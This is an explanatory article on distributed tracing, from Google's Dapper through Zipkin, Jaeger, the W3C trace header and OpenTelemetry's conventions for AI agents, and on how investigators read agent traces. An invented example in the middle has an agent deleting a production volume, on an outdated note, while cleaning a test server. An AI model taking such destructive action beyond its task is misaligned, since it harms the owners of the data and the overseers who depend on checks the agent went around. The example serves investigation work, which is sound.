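# Distributed tracing and site reliability engineering as foundations for investigating AI agents

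## How requests are traced across many computers

Distributed tracing is a technique for recording how one request moves through many computers. Engineers developed it for large web services, where a single click can set off work on hundreds of machines run by dozens of teams. When such a service fails or slows down, the finished web page gives an investigator almost no clue about what the system did or why. Each machine keeps its own log, but a log mixes the work of thousands of users, and usually nothing in it shows which lines belong to the request that went wrong. Tracing links the work done on each machine to the request that caused it. People who investigate AI agents now use the same technique and much of the same software.

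An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next. The model chooses an action, such as a database search, a shell command or a file edit, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit. A record of an agent's path has to cover the assembly of prompts, retrievals from databases and calls to external tools, according to *How Jaeger is evolving to trace AI agents with OpenTelemetry* (2026), from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a non-profit that hosts open source infrastructure projects. In a conventional web service, a programmer defines the possible steps in advance, but an agent's model chooses the steps during the run, so an investigator can't determine from the source code alone which steps the agent took or in what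 order.

Site reliability engineering applies software engineering to the work of running a service. Google began it in the early 2000s, and many other companies adopted it. Site reliability engineers set a numerical target for how often a service must work, measure the service against that target, and automate repetitive manual repairs. They also respond to alarms at any hour, and after a serious failure they write a postmortem, a review that looks for causes in the system and doesn't blame individuals. When a service runs on many machines, much of the evidence in a postmortem comes from traces.

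### Why Google built Dapper

Most tracing software now in use takes its basic design from Dapper, a system that Google built for its own services. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) described it in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, after more than two years of use in production. They illustrate the problem of tracing a request with a web search, which may involve thousands of machines. A front-end server sends the query to many hundreds of other servers, which each search a piece of the index, and to separate systems that check spelling, process advertisements or look for images and news.

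If the results come back late, an engineer who sees only the total time knows that something is slow but has no good way to guess what. Teams add and change services from week to week, so the engineer may not know which ones took part, and nobody is an expert on the internals of all of them. Many services also share machines, so the delay may come from another application's traffic. Sigelman and colleagues report that even Google's most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about the cause of slow responses.

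Dapper had to cover the whole system, because traces are much less useful when even small parts are missing. It also had to run all the time, because strange behaviour is often hard or impossible to reproduce. If tracing slowed services down, the teams running them would switch it off, so the designers kept its overhead very low. Creating and closing a root span, the record that starts a trace, took 204 nanoseconds on average. Other spans took 176 nanoseconds, because they didn't need a new trace identifier. Dapper also recorded only a fraction of all requests.

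### One request, five servers

The simplest example in the paper has five servers. A is the front end, B and C sit behind it, and D and E sit behind C. When a user's request, X, arrives at A, A makes two remote procedure calls (RPCs), one to B and one to C. In an RPC, a program asks another program, usually on a different machine, to run a function and send back the result. B can answer straight away, but C has to call D and E before it can reply to A, which then replies to the user.

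Someone watching the network would see messages among five machines and the time of each. That would be enough if the system were handling only one request. With thousands in progress at once, the observer can't tell whether C called D for X or for another request. Some earlier systems inferred the connections statistically from large numbers of messages. These black-box schemes require no changes to the programs, but they need more data and their results are less exact. Dapper gives each request an identifier at the start and has every program pass it on, which makes inference unnecessary but requires changes to the programs.

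Dapper records each timed operation as a span, which has a name, identifiers, start and end times, and any attributes a programmer chooses to add. A span normally covers one RPC. All spans with the same trace identifier make up a trace.

In this example, small numbers stand in for Dapper's 64-bit identifiers. Request X reaches A with no identifiers attached, so the tracing code in A creates a trace identifier, say 77, and opens span 1, which is the root span because it has no parent. When A calls B, the tracing code opens span 2, records span 1 as its parent, and sends the numbers 77 and 2 with the call. The tracing code in B reads them and logs B's side of the work under span 2. The call from A to C becomes span 3 in the same way. When C calls D, the tracing code in C still holds 77 and 3, so it opens span 4 with span 3 as the parent. The call from C to E becomes span 5, also under span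 3.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Machines that log it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A handles request X | A |
| 2 | 1 | A calls B | A and B |
| 3 | 1 | A calls C | A and C |
| 4 | 3 | C calls D | C and D |
| 5 | 3 | C calls E | C and E |

The trace context is the set of identifiers that pass from caller to callee. It is small, but it must be carried through every hand-over within a program as well as between programs, and it is easier to lose within a program. Within C, Dapper keeps the context in thread-local storage, which is memory that belongs to one thread (a single line of execution in a program). If the thread that received A's call also calls D, the tracing code finds the context there. Often a different thread makes the call, because programs postpone work by wrapping it in a callback, a piece of code to run later, and handing it to whichever thread is free. Google's common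 callback library, with Dapper's additions, stores the context of the thread that created the callback and attaches it to the thread that runs it. Between machines, the RPC library sends the trace and span identifiers from client to server.

Programmers can add their own notes, called annotations, such as a line of text about whether a cache held the answer or the name of the database table in use. When the paper appeared, 70% of spans and 90% of traces had at least one annotation. Dapper limits the total volume of annotations in each span so that heavy logging can't displace the timing data. It stores the names of the functions that programs call but, for privacy, leaves out the contents of the messages unless a programmer adds them.

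### From log files to a tree

In Dapper, each machine wrote its span data to a local log file. A background program then sent the data to a central store in Bigtable, Google's database, where each trace took up one row and each span one column. Bigtable rows can differ in how many columns they fill, so a trace with five spans and a trace with five thousand fit in the same table. Half of the data arrived within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time, the last 2% could take many hours. An engineer might therefore see a trace with pieces missing in the first hour of an incident. For emergencies, Dapper's user interface could read directly from the background programs, which made individual traces available within seconds.

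Rebuilding a trace doesn't require knowing what the services do. The software gathers every record with trace identifier 77 and joins those with the same span identifier, so that A's side of the call to C and C's own side become one span. Then it places each span under its parent. Span 1 has no parent, so it goes at the top, and spans 4 and 5 go under span 3 only because their records list span 3 as the parent. This arrangement doesn't depend on the order in which the records arrived or on the computers' clocks.

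A trace can have gaps if a computer loses its records or fails to pass on the identifiers. If C's log file disappears, the records from A, D and E still hold the numbers of spans 3, 4 and 5, but the parent numbers that C recorded for spans 4 and 5 may be lost. If C runs software that doesn't pass the context on, D receives a call with no identifiers. D's tracing code then starts a new trace that looks normal from outside but has nothing to connect it to request X.

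Drawing the spans on a common timeline does depend on clocks, and the clocks of two machines never agree exactly. Dapper's tools use the fact that a client sends its request before the server receives it, and the server sends its reply before the client receives it. This puts a lower and an upper bound on the server's times. Suppose A logs the call as sent at 100 milliseconds and the reply as received at 160, while C logs the call as received at 95 and the reply as sent at 145. By these logs, C received the call 5 milliseconds before A sent it, so C's clock must be at least 5 milliseconds behind A's. It can't be more than 15 milliseconds behind, or C would have sent the reply after A received it.

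In general, let A send at time *s* and get the reply at time *r*, by A's clock, and let C receive at *s′* and reply at *r′*, by C's clock. If C's clock is ahead of A's by *d* (a negative *d* means it is behind), then

*r′* − *r* ≤ *d* ≤ *s′* − *s*

With the numbers above, *d* lies between −15 and −5 milliseconds. The width of that interval, 10 milliseconds, equals the total time the two messages spent travelling between the machines, so the method is more precise on faster networks. It can't show how those 10 milliseconds were divided between the outward and return trips. C's own working time of 50 milliseconds needs no correction, because both readings come from the same clock.

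### Shared libraries and a separate route for the data

Sigelman and colleagues expected a tracing system to be extremely fragile if it relied on the programmers of Google's thousands of applications, who would leave things out or introduce bugs. The researchers instead put the instrumentation, the code that creates spans, into a few libraries that nearly every Google program already used for threads, control flow (including callbacks) and RPCs. The core instrumentation was fewer than 1,000 lines of C++ and fewer than 800 of Java. Teams that rebuilt their programs with the new versions of these libraries got tracing without writing any code for it.

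Google's standard machine image included the collection program, so virtually every server ran it. Sigelman and colleagues estimated that nearly every production process could produce traces. They had to estimate because Dapper can't detect a process that produces no trace data. In 40 C++ applications and 33 Java applications, out of thousands, programmers had to pass the context on by hand, typically because the application managed its control flow in a non-standard way or Dapper had attributed work to the wrong request. Dapper couldn't trace a very small number of programs that communicated through libraries without instrumentation, for example over raw network sockets.

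The number is as small as seventy-three because of Google's habits as much as Dapper's design. Sigelman and colleagues describe their environment as unusually uniform. Uber's was much more varied (Uber, 2017). Its services used four main programming languages and various communication frameworks, and most of the services behind its core business didn't use the company's own RPC protocol, which had tracing built in. Uber's first widely used tracer, Merckx, kept its data in thread-local storage. That worked until Uber adopted Tornado, a Python framework that handles many requests at once in a single thread, because one store per thread couldn't represent several requests. Merckx also had no way of passing context between services. Dapper's success therefore depends on the assumption that work on a request follows paths the shared libraries can track. Where that assumption fails, programmers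 have to pass the context by hand.

The identifiers have to travel with the request, but Dapper collects the span data out-of-band, meaning separately from the request and its replies. The alternative would be to send the data back inside the replies. D would return its span to C with its answer, C would add its own, and so on up to A. Sigelman and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, traces at Google could easily have thousands of spans, while the replies were often smaller than ten kilobytes. The average span took up 426 bytes in the central store, so a thousand spans would come to about 400 kilobytes, far more than the traffic that engineers wanted to measure. Second, some servers reply to their caller before all of their own backends have finished. If C answered A early and D finished afterwards, there would be no reply left to carry D's span to A.

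### Where Dapper's traces stop short

About 200 Google engineers used Dapper's interface on a typical weekday. The team that ran advertisement review estimated that Dapper had helped them cut response times by two orders of magnitude. They also found queries going to the master copy of a database when a read-only copy would have worked and used fewer resources. An engineer investigating slow web searches found that most involved network trouble on the critical path, the chain of operations that determines the total time. Google's service for collecting program errors attached trace and span identifiers to any error that occurred during a traced request, so an engineer could go directly from the error to everything else that had happened in that request.

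The paper describes some of Dapper's limits, including its handling of batched work. Dapper's model assumes that a system works on one traced request at a time, but a storage server may gather several writes and carry them out in a single disk operation because that's quicker. A span can hold only one trace identifier, so Dapper attributes the whole operation to one of the requests. That request then appears to have caused far more work than it did, and the others appear to have played no part.

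Dapper was designed to trace requests made by a person waiting for an answer, so it doesn't fit offline jobs well. A job that processes a large data set overnight has no such request, so the trace identifier must be attached to something else, perhaps one portion of the job or a range of keys in the input. Whoever sets up the tracing must choose this unit, which determines what a single trace will show.

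A more serious problem for an investigator is that Dapper can locate a slowdown without explaining it. If span 4 of request X, the call to D, took two seconds, D may have processed X inefficiently, or it may have processed X in a millisecond after X waited in a queue behind other requests. X's trace may look the same in both cases, since the other requests belong to other traces. Sigelman and colleagues suggest that programs could record the queue's length as an annotation, or that the tracing system could sample two requests that overlap in time and compare them. Both suggestions are sensible, but the first requires someone to have thought of queues in advance. More generally, the link between a span and its parent records that one operation set off another, which is often a useful part of an explanation but not a full diagnosis.

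Dapper's traces also leave out events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel decides which program runs when and handles the disk and the network, so its events often explain a request's behavior. But the trace context is kept in the application, and Dapper's team found no general and unobtrusive way to tie kernel events to it. They were looking into a compromise in which Dapper would attach snapshots of a few kernel measurements to the active span.

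### From Pinpoint to Zipkin and Jaeger

Sigelman and colleagues remark that Dapper had helped more with performance problems than with finding faults. Faults had been an early concern of previous research. In the 2002 paper *Pinpoint*, Chen, Fratkin and colleagues set out to find the faulty component in a large internet service. The usual methods relied on a fixed model of how components depended on each other, which was hard to get right for a system that kept changing. Pinpoint tagged many real client requests as they travelled through the system, recorded which seemed to succeed or fail, and used data mining to identify the components linked to the failures. Nobody had to read individual traces, but the method required a great many requests and some way of telling success from failure.

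Magpie, described by Barham, Donnelly and colleagues (2004) in *Using Magpie for request extraction and workload modelling*, recorded activity within each machine in more detail. It collected events from applications, middleware and the kernel, including the kernel events that Dapper later left out. An early version used a global identifier, as Pinpoint did. The later version joined events using a schema, written separately for each application, that describes how its events relate. This avoids the work of passing identifiers around correctly but adds the work of writing schemas, and Sigelman and colleagues doubted that this added work could stay hidden from application programmers.

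*X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) widened the scope by tracing requests across different applications and across administrative domains, meaning parts of the network under different management. The researchers tried it on internet name lookups, a three-tier photo-hosting website, and a service that users reached through an overlay network. X-Trace also recorded each time a request passed between layers of software inside a machine, which Dapper's designers thought added too much overhead for their purposes. Dapper differed from these three systems largely by doing less. It relied on one identifier, a handful of libraries and a sample of the traffic, which allowed it to run across virtually all of Google for years.

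Google published the paper but did not release the software. Engineers at Twitter built a basic version of what the paper described during an internal Hack Week, and in 2012 the company released it as open source under the name Zipkin, so any company could now run a tracer of this type. Twitter's *Distributed Systems Tracing with Zipkin* reports that the tool revealed a number of problems that were easy to fix, such as slow database queries and wrong time limits. Like Google, Twitter did most of the instrumentation in a library that its services already shared, in this case Finagle.

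Zipkin's *Architecture* gives an example in which a program fetches the address /foo from another server. The instrumentation adds two headers to the outgoing request, one with the trace identifier *aa* and one with the span identifier *6b*, and records the time. When the reply arrives 386 milliseconds later, the instrumentation records the duration and returns the reply to the program. It then sends the finished span to Zipkin's collector in the background, so a failure in the tracing system can't delay or break the program. The headers carry only identifiers, and other details, such as the operation's name, go to the collector with the span. The collector checks, indexes and stores the data, and a query service retrieves it for the web interface.

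Jaeger began at Uber, where the number of services had grown from about five hundred in the autumn of 2015 to more than two thousand by early 2017. Two engineers in New York started with Zipkin's interface and storage format and replaced them piece by piece. Uber found that Zipkin's backend was well known but its instrumentation was weak outside Java and Scala, so the team wrote consistent libraries for Go, Java, Python and Node.js. They also replaced Zipkin's trees, in which a span has at most one parent, with more general graphs, in which a span can refer to several earlier ones. This allows a batched disk write to be linked to every request it served.

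Uber published the Jaeger backend in 2017. The Linux Foundation's *Announcing Jaeger 1.0 Release!* (2017) introduced the first full version that December, when Jaeger had already run in production at Uber for almost two years. By then Jaeger had joined CNCF, which is part of the Linux Foundation. It reached CNCF's highest maturity level in October 2019.

### A common header

Each of these systems had its own format for the trace context. Zipkin used headers with names such as X-B3-TraceId. Uber's RPC protocol had 25 bytes of binary fields. A request that went from a service with one tool to a service with another lost its context on the way. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) still lists this among the field's problems: traces often break, either because some service drops the context or because it starts the trace afresh. (W3C is the World Wide Web Consortium, which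 sets standards for the web.)

The remedy is a standard header for HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web services use. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), an edited version of a standard from February 2020, defines it and gives this example:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The value has 55 characters, in four fields separated by hyphens. All the fields use lowercase hexadecimal, which writes numbers with the digits 0 to 9 and a to f. The first field, `00`, is the version of the format, and `ff` is forbidden as a version. A service that receives a higher version than it supports reads what it can by the rules of version 00.

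The trace identifier comes next. It is 32 characters (16 bytes) long, twice the length of Dapper's, and stays the same throughout the trace. It should be globally unique because a trace may pass through a cloud provider that serves many customers. W3C prefers generating it randomly over other ways of making it unique. An identifier of all zeros is invalid.

The third field, `b7ad6b7169203331`, is the 8-byte parent identifier. It identifies the caller's current operation, or span, which is a parent only from the receiver's point of view. In each request that the receiver sends onwards, it keeps the trace identifier and replaces the parent identifier with that of its own span. In W3C's example, the next header has `00f067aa0ba902b7` in this position and is otherwise unchanged. In Dapper, the client and server log one RPC under a single span, whereas in OpenTelemetry, the current standard software,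 they normally record a span each, and the server's span has the client's as its parent.

The last field has room for eight on-off flags, but version 00 defines only one, the sampled flag. The value `01` means that the caller may have recorded its part of the trace, and `00` means that it did not. The receiver should respect the flag when deciding whether to record its own part, but it doesn't have to, because the caller may have a bug or the receiver may be overloaded. If a service receives a header with invalid identifiers, it creates a new header, which starts a new trace. A companion header, tracestate, holds up to 32 entries in tracing tools' private formats.

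An outside caller can write anything in a trace header. W3C warns that an attacker could set the sampled flag on every request to overload the tracing system or run up the bill, or could forge trace identifiers so that unrelated requests seem to belong together. It suggests treating callers who have identified themselves differently from those who haven't. This also matters to investigators, because a parent link from outside the service is only as reliable as whoever sent it.

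W3C announced that Level 2, the next version of the standard, adds a flag that marks the trace identifier as random. Tools can then use the identifier itself to decide which traces to keep. In August 2025 Level 2 was a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage of W3C's process. The working group's current charter runs until August 2027.

### One standard for instrumentation

The header lets tools pass the context to one another, but it doesn't standardize the code that creates the spans. For years each vendor had its own code for this, so a company that wanted to change vendors had to replace the libraries in its programs. Two projects tried to solve this problem. OpenTracing, under CNCF, defined a common programming interface so that programmers could write the instrumentation once and connect it to Jaeger or another tracer. OpenCensus, from Google, supplied ready-made libraries that gathered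 metrics (counts and measurements over time) as well as traces. Both were reasonable, but because they competed, there was still no single standard.

OpenTracing and OpenCensus merged in May 2019 to form OpenTelemetry. Its co-creators included Ben Sigelman, the first author of the Dapper paper. According to OpenTelemetry's own history, OpenTracing was archived in January 2022 and OpenCensus in July 2023. OpenTelemetry covers traces, metrics and logs. It publishes a specification, libraries for each of the main programming languages, and the Collector, a program that receives this data, processes it and sends it to whatever tool a company has chosen.

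In 2017, Uber thought it crucial that Jaeger include the instrumentation libraries, to make sure everything worked together. In CNCF's *Jaeger at 10* (2025), the maintainers described instrumentation as the greatest obstacle to the adoption of tracing and were glad to have handed it over to OpenTelemetry. They rebuilt Jaeger on top of the OpenTelemetry Collector and scheduled the last release of the old version for December 2025. According to Jaeger's *Architecture*, the new version still accepts spans in Zipkin's format and Jaeger's older formats, so a company with a mixture of tools can bring its traces together in one place.

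OpenTelemetry reached CNCF's highest level of maturity, called graduation, on 21 May 2026, after an independent security audit and a review of the project's governance. *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports that the project has had more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies since it began. It also ranks the project second in activity among more than 240, behind only Kubernetes, the system for running software on clusters of machines. OpenTelemetry's JavaScript interface had more than 1.36 billion downloads in twelve months, though automated builds inflate that count and make it a poor guide to the number of users. No rival standard of comparable size remains.

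Spans from different programs can be compared only if the programs use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry publishes these shared names as semantic conventions. Five days after the graduation announcement, CNCF still described the conventions for an agent's tasks, memory and actions as emerging drafts. On 10 November 2026, Jaeger's maintainers previewed trace views designed for generative AI, which CNCF listed as experimental.

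## Representing an agent run as spans

An agent run fits the same structure as a web request. The run becomes the root span, and each model call and tool call becomes a span beneath it. The older semantic conventions had no terms for agent runs. Attributes such as HTTP method or database type don't describe a call to a language model, as the database company Greptime points out in *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). In April 2024 OpenTelemetry formed a group to write conventions for generative AI. The group began with model calls and later added agents, tools and quality scores.

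### Five types of span

A `chat` span covers one model call, and an `execute_tool` span covers one tool call. A `retrieval` span covers one search of a document store or similar source. An `invoke_agent` span covers all of an agent's work on a task, so it usually has the other spans beneath it. An `invoke_workflow` span groups several agents that work on one job.

Frameworks, the libraries that run the agent loop, have different concepts for organizing agents, so two frameworks can produce different span trees for the same arrangement of agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* advises creating an `invoke_workflow` span only where the software can reliably tell a workflow from a single agent. CrewAI should create the span because it has a separate concept of a crew of agents, but ADK should not because its workflow agents already produce `invoke_agent`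 spans.

Every attribute has a requirement level. Instrumentation must supply required attributes, and conditionally required ones when their conditions hold. It should supply recommended attributes by default, and leaves out opt-in attributes unless someone switches them on. The table gives the main attributes of each span type. All five span types also need an error type if the operation failed.

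| Span | Usual kind | Required, always or conditionally | Recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | client or internal | operation, provider, agent name and version, conversation identifier, requested model | token counts, finish reasons, temperature | instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| `invoke_workflow` | internal | operation, workflow name | none | messages |
| `chat` | client | operation, provider, requested model, conversation identifier | responding model, token counts, finish reasons, temperature | instructions, messages, tool definitions |
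| `execute_tool` | internal | operation | tool name, type and description, call identifier | arguments, result |
| `retrieval` | client | operation, data source, provider, requested model | server address | query, documents |

The operation's name is the only attribute that all five kinds of span must have. The tool's name is only a recommended attribute, although since version 1.41 the span's name must include it. All model and tool inputs and outputs are opt-in.

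### Client and internal spans

A span's kind shows where the work took place. A client span records the caller's side of a call to another process, usually over a network. An internal span records work inside the caller's process. A `chat` span is normally a client span because most models run on a provider's computers, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* allows an internal span when the model runs in the same process.

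For `invoke_agent`, the span kind matters more. An internal span means the agent loop runs in a program the team controls, as with LangChain and CrewAI agents, so the team's instrumentation can record each model call and tool call as a child span. A client span means the loop runs on someone else's servers, as with AWS Bedrock Agents. The team may then see one long span with no children, unless the provider supplies them. Anthropic began offering this in October 2026, when it added OpenTelemetry export to its Claude Platform as a public beta. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that the export covers Claude Managed Agents as well as direct model calls.

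Tools can also run outside the agent's program, and many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside software. If the agent's program doesn't pass on the trace context, the tool server's work ends up in a separate trace. Version 1.39 of the conventions added MCP spans to fix this. The agent's side records a client span, the tool server records a server span, and the server span goes under the client span if both sides use W3C's header fields. If an `execute_tool` span already exists, the MCP instrumentation adds its details to that span instead of creating a duplicate.

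Someone still has to write the code that creates these spans. Greptime shows that one line can turn on instrumentation for model calls made through OpenAI's Python library. Tool calls are harder to instrument because application code often runs the tools directly, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to instrument those calls by hand. Google could cover most of its programs through a few shared libraries, but each agent framework needs its own instrumentation. Writing it takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work. The agents inspect a framework, write the instrumentation and check the resulting telemetry with a tool called Weaver, while engineers review the plan and the code.

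### An invented run: freeing disk space

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A team asks an agent named disk-helper to free disk space on a test server. The agent makes 12 model calls and 11 tool calls, so the trace has 24 spans, including the root span. At turn 3 the agent reads a note that lists a storage volume, data-02, as unused. The note was correct when it was written, but production has since started using the volume. At turn 9 the agent deletes data-02, and every tool call in the run returns success.

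The tree shows each span's name, with its input tokens on the right. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. The comments after the # signs explain the example and aren't part of the trace.

```
invoke_agent disk-helper                 42,500
├─ chat example-model         turn 1      1,400
├─ execute_tool run_command                      # measures free space
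├─ chat example-model         turn 2      1,700
├─ execute_tool run_command                      # finds large directories
├─ chat example-model         turn 3      2,100
├─ execute_tool read_file                        # reads the outdated note
├─ chat example-model         turn 4      3,000
├─ execute_tool run_command                      # clears a package cache
├─ chat example-model         turn 5      3,200
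├─ execute_tool run_command                      # deletes old logs
├─ chat example-model         turn 6      3,500
├─ execute_tool run_command                      # measures free space
├─ chat example-model         turn 7      3,700
├─ execute_tool list_volumes                     # lists storage volumes
├─ chat example-model         turn 8      4,200
├─ execute_tool run_command                      # deletes old build files
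├─ chat example-model         turn 9      4,600
├─ execute_tool delete_volume                    # deletes data-02
├─ chat example-model         turn 10     4,800
├─ execute_tool run_command                      # measures free space
├─ chat example-model         turn 11     5,000
├─ execute_tool write_file                       # writes a summary
└─ chat example-model         turn 12     5,300  # gives the final answer
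```

An investigator who opens this trace after production has lost data can see which tools the agent used, in what order and for how long. `delete_volume` ran once, at turn 9, and the investigator can compare its start time with the time of the first production alarm. If the two are seconds apart, the investigator has a strong lead within minutes. This works only because the team gave the agent a separate tool for deleting volumes. If the agent had done everything through a general shell tool, the tree would show eleven spans named `execute_tool run_command`, and the deletion would look like the rest.

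### Reading the model calls

Each `chat` span can hold both the model name the program requested and the response name, which is the model the provider reports as having answered. In Greptime's example, a request for gpt-4o might get a response from gpt-4o-2024-08-06. If an agent's behaviour changes on a day when nobody changed its code, an investigator can check the `chat` spans to see whether the response name changed too. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's agent conventions also recommended recording the response name on `invoke_agent`, but version 1.41 no longer lists it there.

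The provider's name is less reliable, because several companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's. The instrumentation may therefore record `openai` when the response came from another company's model. OpenTelemetry suggests that the model names and the server's address may help identify the system in use.

Investigators can use token counts to track the model's input as well as costs. In the disk-space run, the program sends the whole history to the model at every turn, so the input grows each time. The largest jump, 900 tokens, comes between turns 3 and 4. If the model's reply at turn 3 was 100 tokens long, the file that the agent read was about 800. The count never falls afterwards, which suggests that the file's contents were still in the model's input at turn 9. An investigator can infer this without any payloads, but would not know what the file contained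 or whether it mattered.

Providers report token counts differently. Some count tokens from a cache (stored input that the provider doesn't have to process again) separately from new ones. Under OpenTelemetry's rules, the input count should include both. If the provider reported 400 new and 4,200 cached tokens at turn 9, the span should show 4,600. Instrumentation that copied only the first figure would leave out most of the input. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, advises developers to put the counts on a common basis before sending them to a dashboard.

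Tokens can also be counted twice, because the conventions recommend recording token counts on `invoke_agent` spans as well as `chat` spans. In this example, the root span holds 42,500 input tokens, the total of the 12 model calls, so adding up the counts on every span in the trace gives 85,000. To measure usage, an investigator should add up only the `chat` spans.

A finish reason records why the model stopped generating text. The first 11 model calls end with `tool_calls` because the model called a tool. The last, at turn 12, ends with `stop`, which means only that the model finished its reply, whether or not the agent did the job properly. A reason of `length` would mean that the reply reached the token limit, so the agent might have continued with an incomplete answer.

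### What the tree leaves out

Tool arguments are opt-in, so by default the trace doesn't contain the name of the deleted volume. It also omits the text of the note. If the team had switched on payload capture, the investigator could read both, along with the model's replies, but three questions would remain.

The spans don't show whether the deletion was a mistake. `delete_volume` did what the agent requested, so its span has no error type. To find out whether production was using data-02, the investigator has to check another system. Looking for slow spans wouldn't help either. If the run took four minutes, the slowest step might be a harmless 90-second search for large directories.

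The investigator would also want to know why the agent chose that volume. Parent links are little help because all 23 steps have the same parent. The agent's program started each step, so the model call that produced the deletion request appears only as the span before the deletion. The tool call's identifier can connect the two if the team has kept the model's replies, which contain the same identifier. No link connects the note at turn 3 to the deletion six turns later. The model may have relied on the note, on the list of volumes at turn 7, or on neither.

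Finally, the trace doesn't show why the agent was able to delete a production volume from a test server, because a check that nobody built produces no span.

The conventions define an event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which holds a quality score from a separate evaluator, either a program or a person. The score wouldn't necessarily help here, because this run would pass if the evaluator checked only whether the agent had freed disk space.

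### Spans for planning and reasoning

Some developers have tried to fill part of the gap by adding more types of span. In April 2026, a contributor to OpenTelemetry proposed a `plan` operation for the step in which an agent breaks a task into parts. In *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, Krishnachaitanyakc (2026) argues that planning deserves its own span because it has its own duration, error status and place in the tree. The proposal needed no new attributes. The conventions have since added planning, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

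This argument works well for agents that plan in a separate step. If a framework asked the model for a plan before turn 1, a `plan` span could record that call, and an investigator could see whether the plan already included deleting a volume. But disk-helper's model decides what to do next in each ordinary reply, so there is no separate planning operation to time.

AgentTrace, a research framework for logging agents, divides its records into operational, cognitive and contextual ones. The cognitive records contain the model's prompts and its stated reasoning. OpenTelemetry's conventions have no separate reasoning span. Since version 1.41 they have included an attribute for the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning, but this count doesn't show what the model was considering. Wang also notes that agent spans don't expose a model's private reasoning.

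For the disk-space run, a reasoning record could be the most useful item in the trace. If the model had written at turn 9 that the note lists data-02 as unused, the investigator would know where to look. But the record would show only what the model wrote, and the model might have deleted the volume even without the note. The case for `plan` is an argument about how to organize a trace and doesn't rest on any measurement of investigations. A proper test would compare how often investigators find the faulty step in the same failed runs with and without planning and reasoning spans. Until someone shows that these spans help, they are best treated as sources of hypotheses.

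### How the names changed

Investigators often want to compare a failed run with one that worked months earlier, and changes to the conventions make this harder. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and moved chat history into three attributes, for instructions, input messages and output messages. Previously, instrumentation recorded each message as a separate event, which made long conversations difficult to search. Version 1.40 added `retrieval` spans and counts of cached tokens. Version 1.41 added `invoke_workflow` and split `invoke_agent` into client and internal forms.

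Only some of the changes are simple renamings. The table draws on *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of attributes, and on Greptime's version history.

| Older form | Newer form | What a comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system` | `gen_ai.provider.name` | rename, and check the values (`xai` became `x_ai`) |
| `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | rename, and check whether cached tokens are included |
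| `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens` | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | rename |
| `gen_ai.prompt`, `gen_ai.completion` | no direct replacement | rebuild from the stored text |
| one event per message | three attributes for the whole exchange | rebuild the exchange in order |
| no `retrieval` span | `retrieval` span | treat older runs as unknown, not as zero |

These differences are dangerous because they rarely cause an error. If a team searches a year of traces for `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, the total will leave out the older traces, which lack that attribute. A chart of retrievals per run may rise from zero on the day of an upgrade, even though the agent was searching the same documents all along.

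OpenTelemetry's transition rule protects existing dashboards but prolongs the mix of old and new names. Instrumentation that followed version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old names unless the user sets `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. It then produces only the new names, so a team has no overlap period in which to check one set against the other. Two services in one company may also use different names at the same time.

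A team can translate attribute names on the way to storage. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes doing this in the OpenTelemetry Collector. This works well for renamed attributes, but it can't restore a span that the older instrumentation never created.

### Still in development

OpenTelemetry's GenAI semantic conventions are not yet stable. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported on 22 June that OpenTelemetry had stabilized them that month, but the project's pages contradict this. So does Shah's sample code, which uses `gen_ai.system` and `gen_ai.prompt`, both of which OpenTelemetry lists as deprecated.

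OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the generative AI conventions on 5 May so that they could change on their own schedule. Version 1.42 of the main conventions then moved the definitions there, in June by Wang's account. The old address now has only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, which directs readers to the new repository. In the old list of attributes, the current names have the label "moved", which a reader could easily mistake for a sign that OpenTelemetry had abandoned or finished them. Wang found that the new repository labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

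In May, Greptime judged the core concepts stable enough to build on. That seems right for `chat` and `execute_tool`, which have kept their basic meaning through several versions. It is less convincing for the spans that describe how agents plan and work together, since `invoke_workflow` and `plan` were both added in 2026. A talk at Observability Summit North America (2026) also reported that adoption was uneven.

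OpenTelemetry normally lets a trace carry a schema URL, which identifies the version of the naming conventions the trace uses. In late May, the "Schema URL" section of the new repository's front page was empty. But spans usually carry the name and version of the library that created them, so an investigator comparing old and new runs can start there and look up which names that library used.

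## Following causes across turns, sessions and agents

A web request ends when the server sends its reply. The tracing code then closes the root span, and whatever the user does next belongs to another request. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* suits this pattern because it gives each trace a single root span and requires the programmer to make sure every span ends.

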